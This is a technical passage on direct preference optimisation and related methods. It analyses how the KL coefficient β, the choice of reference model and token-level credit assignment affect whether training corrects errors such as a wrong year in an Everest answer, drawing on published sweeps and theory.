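With a KL coefficient of β = 0.1, a change to the policy that adds one unit of KL divergence is worth making only if it raises the average reward by more than 0.1. During training, PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the reward of each response it samples.

DPO never computes a KL term, because that would require sampling responses from the policy. A developer who wants to know how far a DPO model has moved from its reference model must sample from it and measure the divergence separately.

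To see what β does in the DPO loss, write $h$ for the amount by which training has shifted the log-odds of the chosen response against the rejected one:

$$h = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

A smaller β requires a larger change in the policy to reach the same loss. The loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta h)$, where $\beta h$ is the reward margin. For the implicit reward to predict the label with 95% confidence, the margin must reach 2.94, which requires a shift $h$ of 2.94 when β is 1, 29.4 when β is 0.1 and 294 when β is 0.01.

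The gradient for each pair contains the factor $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$. Adam, the usual optimiser, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, which cancels most of the first β's effect on training speed. The main remaining effect of β is on how quickly the pair's weight, $\sigma(-\beta h)$, falls as $h$ grows. When $h$ rises from 0 to 10, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.00005 if β is 1, but only to 0.27 if β is 0.1 and to 0.475 if β is 0.01.

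This restrains the policy only on pairs in the data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example with three possible responses. Suppose the reference model gives each a probability of 1/3, and the data contain two comparisons of the first two responses, with one win each. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the policy gives those two responses equal probabilities. The policy can split all its probability equally between them, or give nearly all of it to the third response, which appears in neither comparison. Both policies have the same loss, whatever the value of β. An explicit KL penalty would distinguish them, because their divergences from the reference model are about 0.41 and 1.1, and it would favour the unchanged reference model over both.

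The 2024 paper also tests this on a toy problem, in which a small recurrent network chooses a path through a tree of actions and learns from a single preference. DPO's runs varied widely, but they tended to move a substantial share of the probability onto paths absent from the data, and raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 or 0.5 did not remove the problem.

### The odds at the exact optimum

When the conditions of the derivation do hold, β has a precise effect on each pair. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, express it through the share of raters, $\alpha$, who prefer the chosen response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, $\alpha = \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the rewards of the two responses. Inverting the logistic function gives

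$$r_w - r_l = \log \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

Substituting this difference into the earlier formula for the optimal policy's odds gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If three raters in four prefer the chosen response, $\alpha$ is 0.75 and $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ is 3. The optimal policy then multiplies the reference odds by 3 at β = 1, by 9 at β = 0.5 and by $3^{10}$, or 59,049, at β = 0.1. Because the exponent is 1/β, a modest preference among raters becomes a near certainty in the policy at the values of β developers commonly use.

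In the Everest example, the reference model generated the version with the wrong year nine times as often as the correct one. If 75% of raters prefer the correct version, the optimal policy at β = 1 still generates the wrong version three times as often as the correct one. At β = 0.5 it generates the two equally often, and at β = 0.1 it generates the correct version 6,561 times as often as the wrong one.

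That pair is easy to correct because its two responses are nearly identical, so their log-probabilities under the reference model differ by only 2.2. Independently written responses can differ by far more. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability 30 lower than the rejected one, perhaps because the chosen response is longer. With $\alpha$ at 0.75, the optimum shifts the log-odds by $1.10/\beta$. The shift is 11 at β = 0.1, which leaves the rejected response far more probable, and 110 at β = 0.01, which is more than enough to make the chosen response more probable. The β that a pair needs depends on the reference model's log-probability gap between the responses and on how often raters prefer the chosen one.

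Chen and colleagues used a dataset that records several raters' votes to calculate what share of pairs the exact optimum would rank correctly. For Google's Gemma 7B IT, the share ranged from 67% to 100%, depending on the β they assumed.

### When every label agrees

If all raters prefer the chosen response, $\alpha$ is 1 and $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ is infinite. The ratio is still infinite when raised to the power $1/\beta$, so the optimal policy never produces the rejected response, whatever the value of $\beta$. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) object to DPO mainly because the KL restraint weakens as preferences become more one-sided and disappears when they are unanimous.

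Unanimous preferences may be rare, but most datasets have only one label for each pair, and a single label always looks unanimous. Suppose 80% of people would prefer one response to another. Whichever response the label favours, the loss is lowest when the policy never produces the other. One time in five, that other response is the one most people prefer. Chen and colleagues also distinguish a true $\alpha$ of 1 from a single rater's vote, which is a poor estimate of $\alpha$.

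RLHF has the same weakness in theory, but Azar and colleagues suggest that it avoids it in practice because the reward model underfits. Developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite, so the KL penalty can still counterbalance them. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection.

Their remedy is Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO). They first show that, under Bradley–Terry, RLHF and DPO maximise an average of the log-odds of being preferred. Log-odds have no upper limit, and they make improvements near certainty very valuable. Raising a preference probability from 98% to 99% increases the log-odds by 0.70, about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%. IPO maximises the probability itself, which cannot exceed 1, and keeps the KL penalty. For a dataset of pairs, this leads to the loss

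$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

where β replaces the symbol τ of the original paper. The DPO loss always falls as $h$ grows. The IPO loss falls until $h$ reaches $1/(2\beta)$ and then rises again, so it pulls the policy back if the shift goes too far. The table shows how much each method multiplies the reference odds at its optimum when a prompt has only two possible responses.

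| β | DPO, 75% of raters agree | DPO, all agree | IPO, 75% agree | IPO, all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | infinite | 1.28 | 1.65 |
| 0.5 | 9 | infinite | 1.65 | 2.72 |
| 0.1 | 59,049 | infinite | 12.2 | 148 |

Azar and colleagues tested the difference on a problem with three actions and one comparison of each pair. The first action beat both others, and the second beat the third. They trained each policy for 18,000 steps and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. DPO converged, at every value of the coefficient, on always choosing the first action. IPO stayed close to the reference policy when the coefficient was large.

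Like DPO, IPO fixes only the odds between responses that appear together in the data. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that a policy can minimise the IPO loss and still have an unbounded KL divergence from the reference model, because the loss does not constrain the probability of a third response outside the data. Azar and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the solution is not unique when the data do not cover every response. IPO also needs a β small enough to correct the error. Suppose the reference model prefers the wrong year by nine to one. At β = 0.5, IPO's target is to multiply the odds of the correct year against the wrong one by 2.72, which leaves the wrong year more probable. At β = 0.1, the target factor is 148, which makes the correct year about 16 times as probable as the wrong one.

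### Reward, divergence and stopping early

The objection to DPO concerns a policy trained to the optimum. In practice, developers train for at most a few passes through the data, and β affects how far the policy moves in that time.

In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier labelled the preference pairs and also served as the true reward, so they could measure each policy's true reward at a given KL divergence. They ran DPO with β at 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5, and PPO with KL targets of 3, 6, 9 and 12. Including the other methods they compared, there were 22 runs. After every 100 training steps, they recorded the average reward and the KL divergence from the reference model.

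DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward. The classifier's labels were deterministic, so in theory β should not matter at the optimum. The result shows that DPO can produce good policies during training, before it reaches that optimum. It is limited evidence about local errors because the model was small and positive sentiment is a property of a whole review.

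In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how optimising an imperfect reward model in ordinary RLHF eventually lowers the quality that the model was meant to represent. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it was unclear whether the same would happen when its policy moved too far. To find out, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) tested DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method with a hinge loss, at seven values of β. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

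All three methods over-optimised. As the KL divergence increased, the win rate first rose and then fell. Many runs with a small β did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse while their divergence kept growing. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the curve that Gao and colleagues had used for RLHF also fitted these win rates well:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

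where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. For small $d$ the first term dominates and quality rises, while for large $d$ the logarithm brings it down. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the exact formula matters less than the hump.

Throughout these experiments, β strongly affected the final KL divergence. Azar and colleagues' argument concerns the optimum, so this result does not contradict it. A larger β makes each pair's gradient fade after a smaller shift, so the model moves less before training ends. β therefore acts together with the learning rate and the length of training to limit how far the model moves. Under the same settings, IPO reached lower divergences than DPO and was less prone to over-optimisation, as expected from its design. The 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or no over-optimisation with IPO.

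A stronger KL penalty does not necessarily protect against local errors. When Rafailov and colleagues compared the log-ratios of sampled summaries with their lengths, length explained more of the variation in the smallest model and in runs with a small KL budget. They suggest that a model relies more on simple features of the data when it has little capacity or can't move far from the reference model. If so, raising β could leave the policy able to learn that annotators prefer longer answers, but not which dates are wrong. This is a conjecture, because the experiment did not test factual corrections.

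### The best β in controlled sweeps

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, tried five values of β on two SFT models. They trained on about 64,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out pairs. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 judges a model's answers to 804 instructions against answers written by GPT-4. The scores are win rates in per cent, adjusted for the judge's preference for long answers.

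| β | Mistral 7B | Tulu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | **16.25** | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate |

Both models improved when β fell below 0.1, the value their original developers had used for DPO, but the safe range was narrow. At 0.01 Mistral had its best score, while Tulu was already worse than before training, and at 0.005 Tulu's output broke down. The small gap between Mistral's scores at 0.02 and 0.01 is weak evidence that 0.01 is better for it, especially since its scores do not rise smoothly as β falls.

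When β was lowered from 0.01 to 0.005, Mistral's win rate fell by almost four points, even though its ranking accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 60.5% to 70.4%. The drop at the bottom of the table therefore did not come from a failure to fit the preferences.

A larger comparison found even lower optimal values. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, tested eight losses with at least six values of β and up to four learning rates in most settings. This design matters because papers that propose new losses often compare them with a poorly tuned DPO. For DPO, the grid ran from 0.001 to 0.1, and the best values were:

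| Model and data | Best β for DPO | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, Reddit summaries | 0.05 | $7 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Llama 3.2 3B, UltraFeedback | 0.01 | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 0.003 | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 0.005 | $3 \times 10^{-7}$ |

The best β was not 0.1 in any of the four settings. It varied by a factor of about 17, and the best learning rate changed as well, so a β that works for one model is a poor guide to another. At β = 0.003, the closed-form optimum for a pair on which 75% of raters agree multiplies the reference model's odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by about $10^{159}$, so the policy would almost never produce the rejected response. If a model trained at this value behaves sensibly, early stopping and the limits of its shared parameters must do much to keep it from reaching that optimum.

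The scale of β also depends on the loss. The best β for SimPO, a method with no reference model, was between 0.5 and 2, far above DPO's values. SimPO averages log-probabilities over the tokens of a response, whereas DPO sums them. For a response of 300 tokens, a β of 1 applied to the average has the same scale as a β of 0.0033 applied to the sum, which is close to DPO's best value for Llama 3.1 8B.

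Gorbatovski and colleagues also added a β to two losses that originally had none, ORPO and ASFT. On the Reddit summaries, the choice of β affected win rates far more than the choice of loss. Tuning β raised ORPO's win rate by 7.0 points and ASFT's by 43.4. With tuning, seven of the eight methods won more than 90% of their comparisons, including DPO (91.2%) and IPO (91.4%), and ASFT won 87.2%.

IPO's near tie with DPO also weakens the practical case for its finite target. IPO performed best with β = 0.001 in all three UltraFeedback settings, which sets the target shift at 500, or more than 1.6 in log-odds per token over a 300-token response. This target is finite, as the theory requires, but so large that it can hardly keep the policy close to the reference model.

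These sweeps measured general quality, mostly with a GPT-4 model as judge. The β that gives the best answers on average may not be the best for correcting rare factual errors.

### The choice of reference model

The effect of β also depends on the reference model, because DPO measures how far the trained model has moved from it. The reference is usually a copy of the SFT model, so DPO keeps the trained model close to the one developers want to improve, including its mistakes.

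Liu and colleagues tested whether DPO needs a reference model by replacing the implicit reward with β times the policy's log-probability alone. They show that this is equivalent to replacing the KL penalty in the RLHF objective with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for varied outputs. With β tuned for each version, Mistral scored 12.84 without a reference model and 16.25 with one. Its answers averaged 745 tokens without a reference model and 359 with one. The reference model therefore improved the results even at a β of 0.01.

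Liu and colleagues then tried stronger models as the reference. For Mistral 7B, the best reference was Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, a more capable model from the same family, which raised the best score from 16.25 to 20.25. Llama 3 70B Instruct was stronger still but gave only 15.37. For Tulu 2, which is based on Llama 2, Llama 3 was the better reference. It gave 11.17, slightly above the 10.46 from using Tulu 2 itself, while the Mistral reference gave 7.85, lower than before training. They suggest that the reference must resemble the policy, but two policies and two outside references are too few to establish this.

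With the better outside reference, the best β was 1 for both policies, compared with 0.01 or 0.02 when the SFT model was the reference. A stronger penalty for moving away from the reference is useful when the reference is a good model. Staying close to it may also limit the gain. Mistral scored 20.25, just below its reference model's 20.55 on the same test.

DPO uses only the reference model's total log-probability for each response, so even a stronger reference does not provide a separate signal about each error. This is also why Tulu could train with Llama 3 as the reference even though the two models split text into different tokens. A reference that assigns a higher probability to the correct date may help, but the loss combines that effect with the effects of wording and length in a single total.

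### One coefficient for every token

Whatever the reference model, β applies equally to every token in a response. If the reference model, in a fixed sentence, writes the wrong digit of the Everest date with probability 0.9 and the right one with probability 0.1, reversing these probabilities adds 1.76 to the KL divergence. Reversing the same probabilities for a harmless choice between "stands" and "lies" adds the same amount. The RLHF penalty is β times 1.76 in both cases, although one change corrects an error and the other only changes the style.

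The DPO loss also depends only on the total shift in log-odds, regardless of which tokens produce it. Suppose the chosen response has the correct date and "lies", while the rejected one has the wrong date and "stands". If training reverses the probabilities of the two verbs and leaves the date alone, the log-odds shift by 4.39. At β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.498. Reversing the probabilities of the digits instead would reduce the loss by the same amount. A smaller β requires a larger total shift to reach the same loss, but it does not determine which tokens change.

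Liu and colleagues found that large changes concentrate on a few tokens. They averaged the change in log-probability after DPO for each token in Mistral's vocabulary. As β fell, more tokens changed sharply. An average change of −10 makes a token about 22,000 times less probable. Liu and colleagues conclude that a constraint on whole sequences does not effectively prevent such extremes.

Among tokens that appeared at least 100 times, the end-of-response marker lost the most probability. The drop was larger at smaller values of β, and the models generally wrote longer answers. A higher β would have kept the marker closer to its original probability, but it would have done the same for a wrong date.

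## How one label for a whole response reaches its tokens

A preference label applies to a whole response, but a language model only ever chooses the next token. Training can therefore change a response only through the probabilities of its tokens. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes DPO as leaving the assignment of credit to tokens implicit. The place to look for it is the implicit reward, which splits into one term per token because the log-probability of a response is a sum:

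$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat r_t, \qquad \hat r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $s_t$ is the prompt and the tokens before position $t$. The per-token reward $\hat r_t$ is positive if training has made the token more probable in that context and negative if training has made it less probable.

### Text as a sequence of choices

The original derivation of DPO treats a response as a single action. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives the same loss from a model in which every token is an action. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and choosing a token appends it to the state. Each choice may earn a reward $r(s_t, y_t)$, and annotators' preferences between responses follow a Bradley–Terry model based on the sum of each response's rewards. If the reward arrives only when the response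 is complete, every term in the sum but the last is zero.

The argument needs a way to value an unfinished response. The optimal value function $V^*(s)$ is the highest score on the RLHF objective, reward minus KL penalty, that any policy can expect from state $s$ onwards. It is zero once the response has ended. Before that it satisfies

$$V^*(s) = \beta \log \sum_{a} \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(s,a) + V^*(s')}{\beta}\right)$$

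where $a$ runs over the vocabulary and $s'$ is $s$ with $a$ appended. This is the $\beta \log Z$ of the original derivation applied to one token, with the value of everything that follows added to the token's own reward. Reinforcement learning calls the sum $r(s,a) + V^*(s')$ the Q-function. The best policy also has the familiar form:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s)}{\beta}\right)$$

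Taking logarithms gives the per-token reward of the best policy:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, y_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

The right-hand side is the token's advantage, meaning how much better it is to choose this token than to be in state $s_t$ with the choice still open. When the advantages of a whole response are added up, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes:

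$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, y_t) - V^*(s_1)$$

The remaining value, $V^*(s_1)$, depends only on the prompt, so it cancels between two responses to the same prompt. Substituting the sums into the Bradley–Terry model gives the DPO loss again, now with a meaning for each term.

The Everest answer gives a small example of how a reward for the whole answer reaches one digit. After naming the climbers and their ascent, the reference model either stops or continues with "in May" and a year, each with probability 0.5. If it continues, it writes 1963 with probability 0.9 and 1953 with probability 0.1. Suppose β is 0.5 and the complete answer has a reward of 3 with the right year, 2.5 with no year and 0 with the wrong year. The value before the decade digit is then $0.5 \log(0.1\,e^{6} + 0.9) \approx 1.86$, and the value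 before the choice to stop or continue is 2.28.

| Ending | Advantage of stopping or writing "in" | Advantage of the digit | Total | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No year | 0.22 | – | 0.22 | 2.5 |
| 1953 | −0.42 | 1.14 | 0.72 | 3 |
| 1963 | −0.42 | −1.86 | −2.28 | 0 |

Each total is the true reward less 2.28. The wrong digit has by far the lowest advantage, although the reward arrives only at the end of the answer. The probability of "in" also falls from 0.50 to 0.22, although there is nothing wrong with the word. A policy that writes "in" has to depart a long way from the reference model at the year that follows, which incurs a KL penalty. A token's advantage therefore depends on both the token itself and what the reference model tends to write next.

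### What enough comparisons would determine

In the example, three rewards for complete answers determine every token's advantage, so annotators don't have to label individual words. The same holds in general, because a policy's probability of a token, given the text before it, is the share of its responses beginning with that text that continue with that token. If the comparisons are varied enough to determine the probability of every complete response, they also determine the probability of every token.

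The strongest reading of the token-level argument is that, with enough varied pairs, labels on whole responses lead to the right token-level policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the log-ratio form can represent any per-token reward, up to differences that affect neither the annotators' predicted choices nor the best policy. These differences exist because part of a reward can move from one token to a neighbouring one without changing a response's total reward. The labels therefore can't show whether annotators objected to "in" or to the year, but the best policy is the same either way.

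*Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion, assuming that a response's reward is a linear combination of token rewards. Both papers caution that how closely the learned values match the true ones depends on the training data. Rafailov and colleagues found some encouraging evidence in a few altered summaries, including one with a false salary, where a DPO model's per-token rewards singled out the false words. But the theorem is about what a policy can represent and where the optimum lies. A policy with too few parameters may settle somewhere else, depending on which pairs the data contain, as the three-response example of Gopalan and colleagues shows.

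### How many comparisons are enough

An answer with 20 details, each right or wrong, has about a million possible versions. No dataset compares them all, so a model has to generalise from the comparisons it is trained on. Theory gives some idea of how hard this is, which depends on how the details combine into the reward.

The most favourable result comes from Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*. They prove that learning from totals needs at most polynomially more data than learning from a reward at every step, provided that the data cover the relevant states and actions. For DPO with $n$ pairs and responses of $H$ steps, their bound on the shortfall from the best policy is, up to a constant,

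$$H^{3/2}\, V_{\max}\, e^{2V_{\max}} \sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the range of the rewards, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model can express and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. The bound assumes that one of these policies is the optimal one. The coverage coefficient, $C$, is the largest factor by which any of them visits a state and action more often than the policy that produced the data.

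For text, the condition on $C$ is hard to meet because the state contains everything written so far, so the last state and action together are the whole response. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of states and actions then reduces to coverage of whole responses. If a policy makes each of 100 tokens 10% more probable, it makes the response about 13,800 times as probable, and the number of pairs that the bound requires grows by the same factor. A policy that changes only the Everest digit, from a probability of 0.1 to 0.98, raises the probability of the correct answer by a factor of less than 10. Learning that change alone would take relatively few pairs, but the bound depends on the worst policy that the model can express, and a language model can express many policies that change probabilities throughout the response.

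Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, work out how many more responses are needed when each response of $H$ steps has one label instead of $H$. When the reward is a sum over steps, learning from one numerical score per response takes on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ responses to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. The known lower bound with a reward at every step is of order $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. For a response of 100 steps, the extra factor is 100, constants aside. They prove that this factor is unavoidable, using a task with two actions at each step and no randomness in what follows each action, so the factor comes only from adding the rewards together. Their algorithm has a guarantee of the same order when it learns from Bradley–Terry comparisons, but it learns separate reward and value models and is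 not DPO.

Learning takes far more responses if a response counts as right only when every step is right. With such labels, Ren and Xie prove that any method learning from a fixed dataset may need on the order of $2^H$ responses. Almost every response in their construction fails, and a failure gives almost no information about which step caused it. This worst case poorly describes a model that is mostly right. If a model gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time, 36% of its answers are entirely right, and comparing those with the failures is informative. The polynomial requirement is more relevant for such a model, but a dataset can still easily be too small to meet it.

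### One margin, many possible changes

With limited data, a model can fit the labels without correcting an error in the rejected response. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses are independently worded answers of 100 tokens each, β is 0.1, and the rejected one contains a wrong digit that the model writes with probability 0.60. A reward margin of 2 requires a total shift of 20 nats (units of natural logarithm) in the log-probabilities. The table shows several ways to produce this shift, with one smaller change for comparison.

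| Change during training | Probability of the wrong digit | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0 | 0.693 |
| The wrong digit falls by 20 nats | 0.000000001 | 2 | 0.127 |
| All 100 tokens of the rejected answer fall by 0.2 | 0.49 | 2 | 0.127 |
| All 200 tokens move by 0.1 in the right direction | 0.54 | 2 | 0.127 |
| Other tokens supply the whole shift | 0.60 | 2 | 0.127 |
| Only the wrong digit changes, falling by 4.1 nats | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.51 |

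A developer would want the result in the last row, because it nearly removes the error and leaves everything else alone. Yet its loss is four times as high as in the rows where the model still makes the error about half the time. The loss falls as the total shift grows, and a small change to every token produces a larger total than a thorough correction of one. Under-correction can therefore occur even when the label is right and the error appears only in the rejected answer.

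The way the shift is distributed across tokens can also change during training. In a run described in *Se-DPO* (2026), the ranking of tokens by the size of their per-token reward moved steadily towards its final order, but the 20% of tokens with the largest rewards overlapped only partly with the top 20% at the end of training. At a checkpoint that ranks pairs well, the tokens that contribute most to that ranking may therefore still be changing.

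### A shared weight that fades

More training doesn't necessarily finish the correction, because the gradient weight that all tokens of a pair share shrinks as the margin grows. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.018 at a margin of 4. If changes in wording bring the margin to 4, the weight on the wrong digit falls below 4% of its initial value, even if the digit is still as probable as it was before training.

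DPO multiplies every token's gradient by the same weight, but the gradients themselves differ in size. A network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, note that the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits has a total size of $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. This is 0.8 for a wrong digit with a probability of 0.60 and 0.02 for one with a probability of 0.99. DPO therefore initially corrects errors least where the model is most confident in them. The gradient grows as the token's probability falls, but by then the shared weight may have shrunk.

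Training on other pairs also makes a pair's weight fade. In a simplified model, the chosen response is more polite in every pair, which adds $a$ to every margin, and the rejected response also has the wrong year in 1% of pairs, which adds $b$ to those margins. Plain gradient descent from zero raises $b$ at most 1% as fast as $a$. When $a$ reaches 4, the average loss is about 0.018 and $b$ is at most 0.04, which shifts the log-odds of the year by at most 0.4 nats when β is 0.1. If the wrong year began with a probability of 0.60 and the right one with 0.40, the wrong one still has a probability of about 0.50. Adam rescales the steps of individual parameters, so real rates will differ, but the weight on each pair fades in the same way.

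### Where the error appears

So far the error has been only in the rejected response. Judges choose between whole answers, so the error may also be in the chosen response, or in both.

| Wrong year appears in | Direct effect of the pair on the wrong year |
|---|---|
| Rejected response only | Lowers its probability |
| Both responses | Raises it in one context and lowers it in the other |
| Chosen response only | Raises its probability |

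When both responses contain the same error, such as a wrong digit in a year, DPO pushes its probability up in the chosen response and down in the rejected one by similar amounts. If the text before the digit is identical in the two responses, the pushes cancel exactly. If the wording differs, the pushes act in different contexts, but much of each push carries over to the other context through shared parameters. Suppose the two contexts shared a single logit for the digit, and the model gave it a probability of 0.60 in the chosen response and 0.70 in the rejected one. The upward push would be proportional to 0.40 and the downward push to 0.30, so the error would become slightly more probable. The pair provides no information about whether the year is correct, so any change in the year's probability is a side effect.

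When only the chosen response contains the error, training reinforces it. If the log-probability of every token in the chosen response rises by 0.2 nats, the probability of a wrong digit in a year rises from 0.60 to 0.73. This can happen even when the label is correct, since an annotator who knows about the error may still prefer the response because it is fuller. The ideal policy would favour a full answer with the right year, but the model can learn that only from other pairs.

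Over a whole dataset, these effects partly cancel. Suppose 100 pairs each contain one answer with the wrong year, and annotators reject that answer in 60 pairs but choose it in the other 40 because it is fuller. If every pair has an equally strong effect, the net result is the same as 20 pairs in which the wrong year is rejected. If annotators instead chose the answer with the wrong year in more than half the pairs, training would favour the wrong year overall, even if most annotators would pick the right year when shown the two years side by side.

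Correct statements in a rejected answer have the opposite problem, because DPO lowers their probability along with the rest. Dutulescu and colleagues point out that a rejected response is rarely wrong throughout. Their method, GAW-PO, compares the gradient of each rejected token with the gradient of the chosen response and with the average gradient of all chosen responses. If lowering the token's probability would work against either, the method gives the token a smaller penalty. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on about 209,000 pairs, and with GAW-PO it averaged 0.97 points higher than with standard DPO across 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering. As they lowered β, DPO's performance deteriorated sharply, while GAW-PO's kept improving.

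The gain is small, and its cause is not entirely clear from the average, because the weights all lie between 0.27 and 0.73 and so GAW-PO also weakens the penalty on rejected responses as a whole. It gives every token of the chosen response full weight, so it still reinforces errors in chosen responses.

### Pairs that differ in one place

A near-identical pair removes much of this ambiguity. Let the two responses first differ at position $k$, and write $\ell_t(y)$ for the log-ratio of token $t$, which is its per-token reward divided by β. The total shift, $h$, then has three parts:

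$$h = \underbrace{\sum_{t<k} \big[\ell_t(y_w) - \ell_t(y_l)\big]}_{\text{shared prefix: exactly } 0} + \underbrace{\ell_k(y_w) - \ell_k(y_l)}_{\text{first difference}} + \underbrace{\sum_{t>k} \ell_t(y_w) - \sum_{t>k} \ell_t(y_l)}_{\text{text after it}}$$

Before position $k$, both responses have the same tokens in the same contexts, so their log-ratios cancel for every setting of the parameters, and so do their gradients. DPO therefore neither rewards nor penalises the true sentences about Nepal and the height of the summit if they come before the year. Step-DPO, which Dutulescu and colleagues describe, uses this property for reasoning problems. A person or a strong model first finds the first incorrect step of a solution, and Step-DPO then compares a correct and an incorrect continuation of the correct steps before it.

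Where the two responses first differ, both digits follow the same text, so the terms that normalise their probabilities cancel. The gradient therefore pushes the right digit's logit up and the wrong digit's logit down, each with a strength of 1. The push stays this strong even when the model is confident of the wrong digit, whereas it would shrink in an independently worded pair. If only the digit can supply the margin, even a modest margin requires a substantial correction. With β at 0.1 and initial probabilities of 0.9 for the wrong digit and 0.1 for the right one, a margin of 0.5 lowers the wrong digit's probability to about 0.06.

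The text after the first difference does not cancel, even if it is identical in both responses, because one copy follows 1953 and the other follows 1963. Suppose the year comes early and 40 identical tokens follow it. If training raises the log-probability of each token by 0.25 nats after 1953 and lowers it by 0.25 nats after 1963, the total shift is 20 nats and the margin is 2, with no change in the probability of either year. The model would write 1963 as often as before, because it generates the year before the text that follows. When it did write 1963, it would be less likely to continue with the same 40 tokens.

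Shared parameters make this outcome harder to reach than the arithmetic suggests. Raising a phrase after one year tends to raise it after the other as well, so the pushes on the two copies largely cancel. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, analyse this interaction. For a small step of gradient descent, with $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities, they find

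$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx c\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \approx c\,\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

where $c$ is the step size times β times the pair's weight. The inner product, $\langle g_w, g_l \rangle$, measures how far the two gradients point in the same direction. Yuan and colleagues show, in simplified models and then in experiments, that it grows as the responses share more tokens. It can be large for the responses as a whole and still be small or negative at the tokens that differ. At the Everest digit, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the inner product of the two gradients with respect to the logits is −0.18, so the pushes on the two digits reinforce each other.

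Subtracting the two changes shows that the log-probability gap rises by $c\,\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative. In a near-identical pair, the shared text contributes little to this rise, so the margin grows mainly through the token that differs, and the weight stays high while that token still needs correcting. However, the overlap can also produce a large inner product, which can make both responses' probabilities fall together. For isolating an error, the best pair has the same text up to the error and little or nothing after it.

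### When the reward depends on a few features

When the two responses in a pair are nearly identical, the label can only concern the few tokens that differ. With ordinary pairs, the model has to learn from the data which tokens matter, and a separate reward model may need fewer pairs than DPO to do this. Shi and colleagues' theorem on sparse rewards, those that depend on only $k$ of $d$ features, gives one reason, which follows directly from the role of the value function.

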